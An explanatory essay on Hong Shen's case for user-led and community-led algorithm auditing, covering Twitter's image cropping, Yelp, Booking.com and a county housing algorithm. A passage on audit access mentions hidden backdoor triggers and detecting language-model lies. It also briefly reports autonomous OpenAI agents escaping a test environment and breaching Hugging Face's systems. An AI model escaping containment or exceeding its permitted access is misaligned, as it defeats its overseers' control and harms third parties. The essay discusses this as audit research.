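# Hong Shen's case for involving users and affected communities in AI auditing

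## What Shen argues and why she thinks expert audits fall short

An algorithm audit tests whether an algorithmic system behaves harmfully. The auditor usually gives the system inputs and examines the outputs, such as the prices a shopping site shows to different customers or the advertisements that appear beside different names. Most methods in the research literature put experts in charge, either at the company that built the system or at an outside university or newspaper. Hong Shen, who studies human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, and her co-authors argue that this leaves out the people best placed to notice certain harms, those who use the systems every day or have to live with their outputs.

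Shen is an assistant research professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Human-Computer Interaction Institute. A Seoul National University profile describes her work as combining human-computer interaction, communications and public policy. An older author note for her book on the Chinese company Alibaba, on the bookseller Abbey's website, describes her research as covering the social effects of information technology and the politics of the global internet industry. Carnegie Mellon lists four of her 2026 papers as work from its AI Measurement Science & Engineering center, a joint venture with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

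*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) is the founding text of this position. Shen and Alicia DeVos share first authorship, and Motahhare Eslami and Kenneth Holstein are co-authors. Much of the evidence comes from earlier studies by Eslami and Holstein that did not involve Shen.

### What formal audits miss

A formal audit is one that experts start and direct. Shen and colleagues use a 2014 taxonomy by Christian Sandvig and others that divides audits into five types. In a code audit, the auditors read the source code. In a noninvasive user audit, they collect users' experiences, for instance by survey. In a scraping audit, they send the system repeated queries under varied conditions. In a sock puppet audit, they create fake accounts with different characteristics. In a crowdsourced or collaborative audit, they hire people to do the testing, often through a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.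 Crowdsourcing brings in many non-experts, but the researchers still decide what each worker tests and what the results mean.

The best evidence that such audits miss problems comes from Holstein and others' 2019 study of commercial machine-learning teams. One team had spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in an image-captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches" and had many other problems.

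Shen and colleagues give three reasons why expert audits fall short. Auditors have cultural blind spots, so they may not recognise a harm, or know where to look for it, if they have never had the relevant experience. The norms around a system also change over time, so an output can become harmful after the audit is over. Finally, users do things with a system that nobody planned for. The paper's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and set up to learn from the people who talked to it. In less than 24 hours it was producing racist and misogynistic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Tay is an awkward example for a case in favour of involving users, since the users who exposed the weakness also caused the harm.

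These reasons show that an audit needs people with the right background, working in the right setting, but they don't quite show that those people should run it. A company could accept every reason and respond by hiring a more varied group of testers. Shen and colleagues answer that hired crowdworkers often have no experience of living with the system under test, and that they work alone on small tasks somebody else designed. Users who audit a system together can follow up one another's findings and decide for themselves what to investigate. Users' control over the audit therefore matters to the argument, and it distinguishes the position from a call for bigger test panels.

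### Auditing as part of ordinary use

Shen and colleagues call the alternative everyday algorithm auditing, in which users detect, understand or question harmful system behaviour during ordinary use. They define it broadly enough to include posting a complaint about a bad output, and they describe three dimensions along which cases vary.

Algorithmic expertise is how much the users know about the technology. The small business owners who questioned the review site Yelp knew little about its software, whereas Latanya Sweeney was a professor of government and technology when a search for her name brought up an advertisement suggesting she had an arrest record. Collectiveness is how much people work together. It differs from the number of people involved, because a thousand users who cannot talk to each other are still working separately. Organicness is how much the audit starts and runs without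 outside direction.

Sweeney's case strains the concept somewhat, because she followed her chance discovery with a systematic study of online advertising. Two other well-known researchers in the paper's collection did much the same, Safiya Noble with Google's results for "black girls" and Joy Buolamwini with facial analysis software that did not detect her face. All three noticed a problem through everyday use and then proved it with formal methods. That fits a modest version of Shen's thesis, in which users and experts need each other, better than one in which users can audit alone.

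Shen and her co-authors draw on two ideas from social theory to explain why they regard complaining about software as more than customer feedback. The first, "everyday resistance", comes from Michel de Certeau and James Scott, who studied how people with little power push back through small, often unnoticed acts rather than organised revolt. A user who keeps probing a system she has no authority to change is doing something similar. The second, "counterpublics", is Nancy Fraser's term for the separate places for discussion that disadvantaged groups often build, where they work out their own account of what is happening to them. Fraser was criticising Jürgen Habermas's picture of a single public sphere in which everybody debates. The paper's example is a group of YouTube creators who suspected in 2019 that the site was cutting off advertising income from videos with LGBTQ+ content. They tested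 the system with new videos, checked each other's results and reached a shared view of how it worked.

### The Twitter cropping case

The paper's main example is a fault in Twitter's image cropping that a user came across by accident. Twitter, now X, used a neural network to crop pictures for the previews in its feed. The network predicted which part of a picture people were most likely to look at, and the software centred the preview there. In September 2020, Colin Madland, a researcher, tweeted that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Madland posted a wide screenshot of the two of them side by side, and Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin.

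Madland suspected that skin colour was the cause and posted the same picture flipped, so that the two faces changed sides. The preview showed the lighter face again, so the software was not simply favouring the left or the right.

Other users joined in. One put the US senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a very long picture and Barack Obama at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone then suggested that the software might favor red, because McConnell was wearing a red tie and Obama a blue one, but the preview still showed McConnell after the ties were swapped. Users then varied the background, the contrast, the number of people and the range of skin tones, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs.

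Twitter had said it tested the system for bias before using it. After the story reached the press, the company promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping, give users more control, and make sure the preview someone saw while writing a tweet matched the published one.

Shen and colleagues use the case to illustrate four phases of an everyday audit. The first is initiation, when Madland discovered the problem by chance, though his attention to a similar fault in Zoom perhaps made this more likely. In the second, awareness raising, users brought others in by tweeting and retweeting. In the third, hypothesising and testing, they proposed causes and tried to rule them out. The fourth, remediation, is the change that follows, in this case Twitter's promise of a new approach. The phases can overlap or come in a different order, and many audits stop before the last one. Shen and colleagues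 also count press coverage as remediation, which seems generous, since coverage doesn't change the system. Even a real fix may not last. Google announced in 2020 that it had dealt with gender stereotypes in its translation service, but users found them again in other languages the following year.

The tie swap was a good experiment because it changed only the proposed alternative cause, and the result stayed the same. But it tested a single pair of politicians, and people are more likely to share striking results than dull ones, so the examples users posted cannot show how often the software favoured lighter faces. Only Twitter's own later measurement established the size of the difference. Experts had little involvement during the audit. A Twitter engineering lead did join the thread to explain that the cropping system did not use facial recognition. Shen and colleagues describe this in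 one place as input that the users' tests invalidated, but elsewhere as an example of the useful feedback developers can give.

### Publicity and proof

The same cropping software had already drawn a complaint in January 2019, when the news site VentureBeat tweeted an article with a picture of two women and two men. The preview cut off both women's heads and centred on their chests, but left the men's heads in the frame. Hardly anyone joined the discussion and little testing followed. The difference in response had little to do with the software. Reach doesn't explain it either, because the people who started the two audits had followings of similar size. The authors wonder whether the Black Lives Matter movement had made people more alert to race in 2020, or whether the racial test spread because it was easy to copy and vary, but they leave the question open.

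The other two cases concern rating sites and show the difficulty more clearly. From about 2011, small business owners noticed that favourable reviews vanished from their Yelp pages after they had refused to buy advertising. Boris Levitt, a furniture restorer, said that he turned down a sales call when his rating was 4.5 stars and that two days later several five-star reviews had gone, leaving him at 3.5. The paper cites a finding that an extra half star made restaurants 30 to 49% more likely to fill their seats. Owners compared experiences on Yelp's forums, where some posters suggested a more innocent explanation, that the filter was removing reviews from accounts that looked fake.

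Shen and colleagues mistakenly write that the affair led to almost 700 lawsuits. An article they cite for the number, MuckRock's *Read nearly 700 FTC complaints regarding Yelp*, is about complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The Daily Meal's *Federal Trade Commission Releases 685 Yelp Complaints* gives the exact count. The error probably came from another of their sources, the website AI Laws, according to which the complaints "escalated into almost 700 lawsuits". By 2014, the total since 2008 had reached 2,046 complaints, according to Consumerist's *Yelp’s Controversial Business Tactics Contribute To 2,000 Complaints Received by FTC*. The agency looked into Yelp twice without bringing a case, as Fortune reported in 2015.

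Business owners, including Levitt, also sued Yelp. The paper attributes the failure of these lawsuits to a lack of scientific evidence, but Levitt's failed largely on legal grounds. The Ninth Circuit held in *Levitt v. Yelp! Inc* (2014) that manipulating reviews, "assuming it occurred", would not have amounted to extortion, because the owners had no prior right to have favourable reviews on the site. The court therefore never decided whether Yelp's filter punished businesses that refused to advertise. The judges did find too few facts behind a narrower accusation, that Yelp had written bad reviews itself. Goldman (2014), in *Ninth Circuit Says Yelp Doesn’t Extort Businesses*, stressed how narrow the court's idea of extortion was and noted that Yelp still faced other claims, including one for false advertising.

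There is some reason to doubt that it did. Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, found that Yelp filtered roughly 16% of restaurant reviews and that the filtered ones tended to be more extreme, whether positive or negative. With a filter removing about one review in six and a sales team phoning businesses all over the country, many owners would lose a few five-star reviews soon after a sales call by coincidence. Self-interest also affects what people conclude. Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues (2019) found that users questioned or defended the filter depending on how engaged they were with it and what they gained from it.

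Booking.com guests who hated their stay and gave the lowest mark in every category expected a total of 0 or 1 out of 10, but the result was 2.5. *How Booking.com manipulates you*, a 2017 blog post, explains why. Each category could score only 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10, and the total was the average, so no hotel could score below 2.5. Choosing the second-lowest mark throughout produced a 5, whereas four evenly spaced marks from 0 to 10 would have given 3.3. The inflation disappeared at the top of the scale, so bad hotels benefited most.

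Eslami, Vaccaro and colleagues confirmed this with a formal audit in *Be Careful; Things Can Be Worse than They Appear* (2017). They compared the ratings of 803 hotels on three sites and found that one site's system rated low-to-medium quality hotels significantly higher, by up to 37%. They also analysed the reviews of 162 users who had discovered the problem independently. Those users had nowhere on the site to talk to each other, so they put their warnings in the hotel reviews.

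Yelp's critics won wide publicity without proving bias, while Booking.com's users found a real distortion that few people heard about. Shen and colleagues suggest that the business owners criticizing Yelp had more at stake, or that working together attracts attention. Both explanations are plausible, but neither depends on whether the accusation was true. They also consider a change by the platform perhaps the most effective kind of remediation. By that standard the Booking.com audit did better, because the site later lowered its minimum score to 1 and let guests set the overall mark themselves, although they are only guessing that users' complaints caused this. The Twitter case supports the paper's suggestion that everyday audits are most powerful when people conduct them collectively, but the Yelp and Booking.com cases offer very little support for it.

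### One bad output or a pattern

The distinction between instance-based and comparison-based auditing in the paper's design proposals helps explain these results. In instance-based auditing, a single output is enough to make the case. When the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled his Black friends as "gorillas", nobody needed to know how often it happened or whether white people ever got the same label, because the software should never do it. In comparison-based auditing, the harm lies in a pattern that only a comparison of many outputs can show. One advertisement about an arrest record beside Sweeney's name could have appeared by chance, so she searched for many names and compared the advertisements shown with Black-sounding names to those shown with other names.

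Anyone could check Booking.com's floor by entering the lowest marks and seeing 2.5 come back. Testing the Yelp accusation required comparing how often the filter removed reviews of advertisers and of similar businesses that did not advertise, and the owners, who each watched a single page, did not have that data. The Twitter case also needed a comparison, but any user could make new test pictures for free and see the result at once. What lay people can establish seems to depend heavily on the kind of harm and on whether they can run the system themselves. Shen and colleagues concede that everyday auditors typically lack the statistics for comparisons, and offer this as a reason to give them help.

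### Five kinds of support

Shen and her coauthors propose five kinds of support for users who audit AI systems. One is community guidance, which gives users places to talk and ways to build on each other's findings, such as votes that bring the most severe reports to the top. But a company that owns the forum, as Yelp did, may be tempted to suppress discussion of its own faults.

Expert guidance would mean developers, researchers or regulators commenting on users' theories or suggesting where to look. One model is ImageNet Roulette, a website that Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen built. It showed people how a system trained on a well-known collection of pictures labelled photographs they chose, and left them to decide what to do with the tool. The danger is that experts may dominate the discussion and users may stop feeling that the audit is theirs.

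Algorithmic guidance is software that picks out cases worth a user's time, particularly those where a model is confident and wrong. Organisational guidance would encourage people to take on different roles: spotting problems, working out how far a problem extends, spreading the word or writing summaries. Nobody reliably did the summarising in any of the cases studied, which the authors call a major challenge. They name no specific drawback to either proposal, but both have one. The software will direct users towards the errors it can detect, and assigned roles take away some of the spontaneity that the paper values.

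The fifth support is incentives, in money or reputation, though Shen and colleagues worry that payment could weaken the motives people already have. Twitter ran a "bias bounty" in 2021, modelled on the rewards companies pay hackers for reporting security flaws, but it relied heavily on entrants with technical skills. Companies need incentives too, and Shen and colleagues doubt that goodwill and bad publicity will always be enough, so they also call for policy and legal measures.

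The argument rests on a small and unusual set of cases. Shen and colleagues started from high-profile examples they already knew, drew keywords from them, and searched news and social media until they had 15. They chose four to study closely, partly for variety and partly because discussion threads, articles or earlier research were available. This kind of search finds audits that attracted attention. It mostly misses complaints that got no replies and confident accusations that proved wrong and were forgotten. The paper can therefore show that users sometimes catch what experts have missed, but it cannot estimate how often users are right, which researchers studied in later experiments. Shen and colleagues acknowledge these limits, calling the work highly exploratory and their account of the phases "a set of untested assumptions".

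## How well ordinary users detect AI harms

The simplest reason to leave audits to experts is that everyday auditors usually lack the samples and statistics to prove a comparison-based claim, such as that a system treats one group worse than another. Experts may also have more access to the system. Ordinary users have black-box access at best, which means they can only enter inputs and read outputs, while an auditor with white-box access can inspect and alter the model itself. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that black-box access isn't enough because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Testers may never find the hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, and some harmful abilities only appear when somebody trains the model further. A developer who knows what the testers will ask can also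 correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

This argument also counts against many expert audits. According to Casper and colleagues, outside auditors of the leading models mostly had only black-box access in early 2024. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the milder argument that black-box access is the minimum an audit needs, partly because outputs show how the system would behave in practice.

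Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access helps auditors. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the networks' size, how much of a model they could see and how many queries they could make. One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the larger auditing networks, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the outputs already contain what an auditor needs to compare two averages. Access mattered far more when the task was to catch a developer passing off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Auditing networks that saw only the final prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries they had.

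The models in both tasks were tiny, so the figures will not carry over to a commercial chatbot. Still, they suggest that users who try to prove bias mainly lack data, which they could collect together or get from a company, while a crowd that sees only outputs has little hope of catching a developer who fakes them. Auditors with internal access can miss deception too. Goyal and colleagues also trained auditing networks to spot lies by four large language models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the networks with full access and the most data scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on new kinds.

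Regulators can also hold professional auditors to standards, which they can't do with users who post on Twitter. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose accreditation, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms, and a body to audit the auditors. They also want auditors to interview staff and read governance records, which ordinary users can't do.

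Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments still rely on public information, and that developers who do grant deeper access can heavily influence what the assessors examine and publish. Goyal and colleagues give a recent example. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report. In practice, the alternative to relying on users is often relying on experts who also see little.

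### Checking the Twitter claims

Twitter's image cropping is a rare case in which users' complaints can be checked, because the company's own researchers later measured the behaviour. For *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra joined two random celebrity photographs side by side and recorded which person the software selected as the focus. They did this 10,000 times for each pairing of groups. The table combines their figure for white women and Black men with those Twitter published in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). A system that selected both groups equally often would score 50%.

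| Groups compared | How often the software chose the first group |
|---|---|
| White women and Black men | 63.5% |
| Women and men | 58% |
| White women and Black women | 57% |
| White people and Black people | 54% |
| White men and Black men | 52% |

Users were right that the software favoured white people. Their most famous evidence was a preview that chose Mitch McConnell over Barack Obama every time, but this was a poor guide to pairs of men in general. The racial preference among men was very small, and measuring it with a margin of error of two percentage points would take about 2,400 random pairs. Some users also reported that the software preferred men to women, but measurements showed that it favoured women, with a gap twice as large as the racial one.

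Even the racial preference depended on the pictures. One user ran 92 trials with a standard research collection of faces and found that the software favored Black people. Yee and colleagues suspect that contrast explains this, though they call the explanation speculative. The research photographs had plain white backgrounds, while most of the celebrity photographs had dark ones. When they scored each celebrity photograph separately instead of joining two, the preference for white men became a preference for Black men. Their results are also limited in precision because the 10,000 pairs reused a much smaller stock of photographs, including only 213 of white women.

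Users noticed bias in Twitter's image cropping that the company's experts had at first missed. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes an earlier test that found no racial or gender bias. The test used 200 trials for each pair of groups, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so it could easily miss a four-point gap.

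Yee and colleagues also tested the older complaint that Twitter's previews cut off women's heads. They checked 100 tall photographs of each gender and found that at most three in a hundred crops missed the head, usually because the software had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. They concluded that the model might not have a "male gaze". Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane (2022), in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, started from the pictures that users had posted, which came from red-carpet events with sponsors' logos in the background. They collected 336 similar photographs of women, and Twitter's software cropped 138 of them, or 41%, in the way users had described.

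The cropping software had often focused on a logo or an accessory, so anyone who thought it was targeting women's bodies was probably wrong about the cause. But the bad crops were real, and they were common in red-carpet photos, which Twitter's general sample did not single out. This is good evidence for Shen's point about context, although Prabhu and colleagues included no men, so they cannot show whether men on the same red carpets fared better.

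Yee and colleagues argued for giving users more control regardless of the size of these gaps, because treating every group equally would still have left users without a say in how they appeared.

### How people search and what they notice

Shen and several co-authors have studied how users come to notice harmful AI behaviour. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked 23 people to look for harmful results in Google Images while explaining their thinking aloud. The participants then kept a diary for 14 days of harmful behaviour in the systems they used, and later discussed some of the cases in groups. The diaries produced 160 reports, on biases of race, gender, age, disability, religion and more. The researchers paid $5 a report for up to six reports per participant, so at least 22 reports were unpaid.

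Participants mostly chose where to search based on their own experience of prejudice, and the group discussions helped them make sense of what they found. That works well if the group is varied, but twice as many women as men took part, even though the researchers invited every man who filled in the form, and no volunteer identified as very conservative. DeVos and colleagues also let participants decide what counted as harmful, which suits a study of how people think but leaves no way to tell how many of the 160 reports were mistaken. No expert team searched the same systems for comparison.

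Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024) tested the role of experience on a larger scale in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users’ Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*. They showed 2,197 people examples of image search results and asked them to rate the harm. Participants from marginalised gender or sexual orientation groups were more likely to rate the examples as severely harmful, though higher ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Participants from marginalised racial groups showed no similar pattern, so an organisation that recruits auditors by demographic category alone may not get people as sensitive to harm as it expects. Because the researchers chose the examples, the experiment tested how people judge a possible harm shown to them, which is easier than finding one themselves.

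Two projects outside Shen's group also suggest that ordinary users can detect AI harms. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford had 17 people without technical training examine a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Each participant rated a small number of comments, and software used those ratings to estimate how they would rate many others. The participants found faults that formal audits had already reported as well as less familiar ones, such as the model flagging slurs that marginalised groups have reclaimed. This study comes closest to comparing users with experts, although it compared their findings with earlier published audits rather than with experts doing the same task. In *DisaBench* (2026), disabled participants identified harms that people needed experience of disability to recognise. Shen and colleagues had worried about this kind of blind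 spot in 2021.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), including Shen, studied what happens when large numbers of people join in. For *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, they collected 17,984 tweets from four cases. Two were Twitter's cropping and ImageNet Roulette. The others were Portrait AI, an app that redrew photographs as paintings and often made people of other races look white, and the Apple Card, which often gave husbands much higher credit limits than their wives. The researchers sorted 1,800 tweets by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. Some tweets proposed explanations or supplied evidence, while others spread the word, put the problem in a wider context or expressed anger. A small group contributed far more than everybody else.

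At least three of the four audits led to some change, and Li and colleagues think publicity and anger were especially important in getting a response. That fits the Yelp case, where business owners won attention without proof. So a campaign's success is weak evidence that its claims were true. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated the Apple Card complaints and, in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), found no unlawful discrimination. Li and colleagues classified tweets by what they contributed to the audit, so their study doesn't show how often the users' explanations were right.

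### Harms that users don't see

These studies all concern people who can try the system themselves, but generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, often harms people who haven't used it. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), a different team that also included Shen, examined 499 publicly reported incidents. They recorded who was harmed and the failure modes involved, meaning recurring technical or social breakdowns that can lead to harm. Most incidents harmed people who had not used the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image or a magazine flooded with machine-written submissions. The most common failure mode was malicious use, with 198 incidents. Hallucination, where a system presents something false as fact, accounted for 56.

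Malicious use is a problem for the idea of auditing through everyday use, because the user is the one doing the harm and has no reason to report it. The victim of a deepfake may know that something is wrong, but she has no prompt to vary and may not know which system made the picture. She belongs to what researchers call an affected community, meaning people whose lives a system's outputs change whether or not they use it. These people can report a harm much more easily than they can test its cause, so they mostly cannot do the hypothesising and testing that made the Twitter case impressive.

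The incident counts don't measure how common each harm is. Li and colleagues warn that such databases probably contain too many sensational deepfakes and too few problems that companies discover internally, and that they tend to miss harms that build up slowly, such as a loss of critical thinking. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone had been harmed, the researchers assumed someone had. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most harm fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, which seems plausible, but the earlier team also classified incidents with language models, whereas Li and colleagues did it by hand.

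*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), a later study by mostly the same team, examined which risks the public notices. In it, 960 people in the United States each read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Half read only what someone was using Waso for, such as finding a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and said what might go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong, in this case that the recipe contained nuts, and judged how likely that was.

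Of the answers about what might go wrong, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned hallucination. People rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect and use data, although these were the two most common failure modes in the incident study. This is likely because users often see bad answers but seldom see where the training data came from. People who did not use generative AI raised data collection more often, and one of them said the technology was built on theft. At the other extreme, a participant wrote, "I feel like AI is non biased and fact based."

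People may recognise a problem even if they don't mention it themselves. Most scenarios asked people to imagine using Waso, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have discouraged participants from thinking about users who cause harm. When participants read about failures caused by how people use AI, they tended to rate these as more likely than other failures. Everyone who read that students were having Waso write their essays considered it very likely. Concrete situations also brought out a wider range of worries. When asked about AI in general, people who saw drawbacks mostly mentioned effects on society, such as job losses, or on the environment, but the recipe scenario made them think of physical injury.

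The survey measured what came to mind when people read a story, and did not require them to find faults in real AI output. Its participants were also unusually familiar with the technology: about 93% used at least one generative AI tool, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey that Li and colleagues cite. A less experienced group might well notice less. The expert review was also an imperfect standard for judging participants' answers. Li and colleagues asked four specialists to check each scenario, and for three of the 24 scenarios, at least two specialists disagreed with the team's account of what had gone wrong.

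When asked who should address the harms of generative AI, 48.9% of participants named government or regulators, 46.7% named AI companies, 11.6% named end users and 7.1% named the general public. Many wanted several of these groups to share the work. Few mentioned researchers or auditors. One participant suggested a council of scientists and programmers but doubted that it would achieve much, because "the tech industry has free range to just run right over consumers."

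## Who judges harm in public services and who must act

Everyday auditing works only for people who use a system, and many people affected by public-sector algorithms never use them. In a county that uses an algorithm to rank homeless people for housing, a worker presses a button, the software pulls the applicant's government records, and the resulting score determines which waiting list the applicant joins. The applicant can't try different inputs, as Twitter's users did, and may not even know an algorithm is involved.

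For *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023), Lin, Schwanke, Shen and colleagues asked 1,566 residents of the county around Pittsburgh whether they knew of any algorithm that local government used to make decisions. Only 8% did. About two thirds recognised at least one local tool from a list of names, but smart traffic lights were by far the best known. The respondents had all volunteered for a research registry, and only a fifth of those invited replied, so the wider public may know even less.

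Shen and her co-authors therefore begin by explaining the system to the people it affects. They also ask them whether it measures the right thing, whereas Twitter's users mostly took it for granted that favouring lighter faces was wrong and argued about whether the software did so. Two people who fully understand a housing algorithm can still disagree about what it should measure. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (2022), a position paper Shen co-wrote, is about publics in the sense of groups that form around a disputed decision.

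### A housing algorithm in eight comic strips

In *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI Used in Homeless Services* (2023), Kuo, Shen and colleagues studied a system that a US county had been using for more than two years. They call it the Housing Allocation Algorithm and don't name the county, though the technical reports they cite are Allegheny County's. Ottawa and London, Ontario, are turning to similar AI tools to predict chronic homelessness, according to *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025).

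The county had housing for fewer than half of the people who needed it. It used to rank them with a long questionnaire that asked, for instance, whether they had exchanged sex for money. Officials worried that people would answer such questions inaccurately and that the questions would make them relive traumatic experiences. Those seem like good reasons to want a replacement.

The new system relies on records the county already holds. It estimates three risks for an applicant who stays homeless for another 12 months: visiting an emergency room more than four times, having a psychiatric hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), and going to jail. It combines these into a score from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning higher risk. Workers can use a revised questionnaire instead if the county has less than 90 days of data on someone, or if they think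 the score is wrong.

Kuo and colleagues interviewed 12 people who were or had been homeless, five staff of non-profit services and four county workers who used the algorithm. They interviewed each person individually, for nearly two hours on average, and paid them $60 each. To explain the system, they turned the county's technical reports into eight comic strips, one for each stage of building an AI system, from choosing the problem and the data to deployment and feedback.

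Each strip led up to a decision the developers had faced, such as which events to treat as signs of harm, and left a panel blank for the participant's answer. The researchers then showed some answers from earlier participants before revealing what the county had chosen, so participants had to think about the decision first. The one-to-one format also let homeless people respond to county workers' opinions without sitting in a room with them.

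Some participants objected to ranking people at all and wanted the county to focus on more housing or on prevention. Others accepted that scarce housing has to be prioritized but disputed the measure of need. Emergency visits, psychiatric stays and jail bookings all cost public bodies money, and one service provider suspected that the algorithm measured "financial cost to systems that have power" more than harm to people.

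Participants objected that people who avoid hospitals have fewer records, so the algorithm may underestimate their risk. One man had left a hospital in pain after staff searched him three times. A county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week, then moves into a tent and stops going. That person's health has probably got worse, but their record makes it look better. Participants also pointed out that young adults and newly homeless people may have no file, and that a person's situation can change over a weekend.

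County workers also complained about how they had to use the system. They did not know how it weighed the data, and one said the developers had told her supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". This worker had a client with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored only three. Workers could rerun the assessment with the revised questionnaire, but she said they were "really not supposed to do that". Some homeless participants thought this questionnaire was easy to game, and one said being "a really good test taker" was the way to get in.

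Some of these objections are factual. The county could track what happens to applicants with low scores to find out whether the score misses people who avoid hospitals. Kuo and colleagues did not test this, so their study can't show how often the algorithm is wrong. Other objections concern values, such as whether a jail booking should count for more than living in fear of an abusive partner. Statistics can't settle such questions, and data scientists have no special authority to answer them. The argument for asking affected people about them doesn't depend on how well those people detect faults.

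The people consulted disagree, so someone still has to choose between their views. One service provider asked how a system could be fair if it ignored race, while a Black participant who was homeless thought race should not matter.

Before the county introduced the algorithm, people outside its government had more influence over the choice of data. A service provider recalled discussing at least once a year which questions to add to the old questionnaire. The county held a few sessions to introduce the algorithm, but participants remembered no follow-up, and one county worker doubted that homeless people could give useful feedback on it. The interviews are good evidence against that doubt, since participants without technical training identified plausible faults in the choice of data after someone explained it.

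Shen had already worked on helping communities settle such disagreements. The Model Card Authoring Toolkit, which she presented with Leijie Wang and others in 2022, helps people compare versions of a model and deliberate over their trade-offs. They tried it with English and Dutch Wikipedia editors, who discussed where to set the threshold for software that predicts the quality of edits. A stricter threshold catches more vandalism but flags more honest mistakes. Unlike homeless people in a county's housing system, Wikipedia's editors already make many of their own rules. Kuo has since continued working on community-driven evaluation and policy design without Shen, including on Wikibench (2024), also for Wikipedia.

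### From objections to proposals

The next study, *AI Failure Cards* (Tang, Zhi and colleagues, 2024), began when members of the local homeless community approached two of the researchers about the algorithm's failures. The team, which again included Shen, designed a set of cards with two service providers, who became co-authors. The providers collected 45 accounts of people whom the community believed the algorithm had harmed. The team sorted these into seven types of failure, including misleading measures of need, training data that does not match the people the system now ranks, and the lack of any way to contest a decision. It then wrote a fictional story for each type, which protected the people in the original accounts.

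A failure card tells one of these stories in four comic panels. They introduce a person, show the algorithm failing, describe the harm, and explain how the failure caused it. Below them is a question about what could help people in that situation. One card is about Charlie, who refuses mental health care because of earlier mistreatment in institutions. The algorithm counts psychiatric stays as a sign of need, so refusing care lowers Charlie's score.

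Tang and colleagues recruited 11 people with experience of homelessness, eight frontline workers and service providers, and three policy advocates. Each group met separately. Sessions began with cards explaining how the algorithm works. Participants then went through the seven failure cards one at a time and talked about similar experiences. The researchers also had cards with possible remedies and added ideas from earlier sessions to them, so the groups could respond to each other without meeting. Sessions lasted about an hour and a half, and participants again received $60.

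Many participants wanted the county to consider written accounts of a person's situation as well as counts of hospital visits. Others proposed that it regularly check in with applicants and audit the system, let outreach workers present evidence that a low score is wrong, and require an impact assessment before buying such tools. One worker suggested counting visits to street medical teams, which some homeless people trust more than hospitals, and said the teams already kept the records. But two participants in the earlier study had said that medical outreach and free clinics did not track people's records, so someone would need to check that the data exist before the county could use this measure.

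Frontline workers were already finding ways around the algorithm. They asked about a person's life until domestic violence became clear, rather than asking directly whether the person was a victim. A small group had written its own assessment sheet to support referrals to the county when the algorithm missed someone's needs. These efforts probably help applicants, but they also make the outcome depend on how skilled and how busy their caseworkers are. One caseworker had told a participant that she had too many clients.

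Tang and colleagues conclude that the cards improved participants' understanding of AI failures. They base this on what participants said during the sessions, and did not test participants' knowledge or use a comparison group. The cards also described only failures, so the sessions could not show whether participants would have preferred the algorithm to the old questionnaire after hearing the case for both.

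The cards became part of a larger project, CommunityAI, which Shen and her collaborators started in 2023. Its first funding came from Carnegie Mellon's Block Center for Technology and Society. According to the centre's profile of the project, *CommunityAI*, Shen teaches the method in lectures and workshops, and students at the University of Pittsburgh's School of Social Work are learning to use it. The US National Science Foundation has funded partnerships in other states, with new ones starting in New York and Utah.

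One partner is Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, a mental health charity run by people who have used such services. Shen's team worked with its staff to build PeerCoPilot, a chatbot that helps these peer workers plan clients' wellness goals and check which benefits clients can claim. The team is now designing an AI system with a community, whereas in the housing studies it helped one judge a system that a government had imposed.

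According to the profile, the team has built the cards and the chatbot, formed partnerships and trained students. Shen says the goal is to "empower the people most affected by these systems" to take part in designing and deploying them. But the profile includes no figures on whether PeerCoPilot's advice is accurate or its clients are better off, and no example of an agency that changed a system because of the cards.

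### Consultation and control

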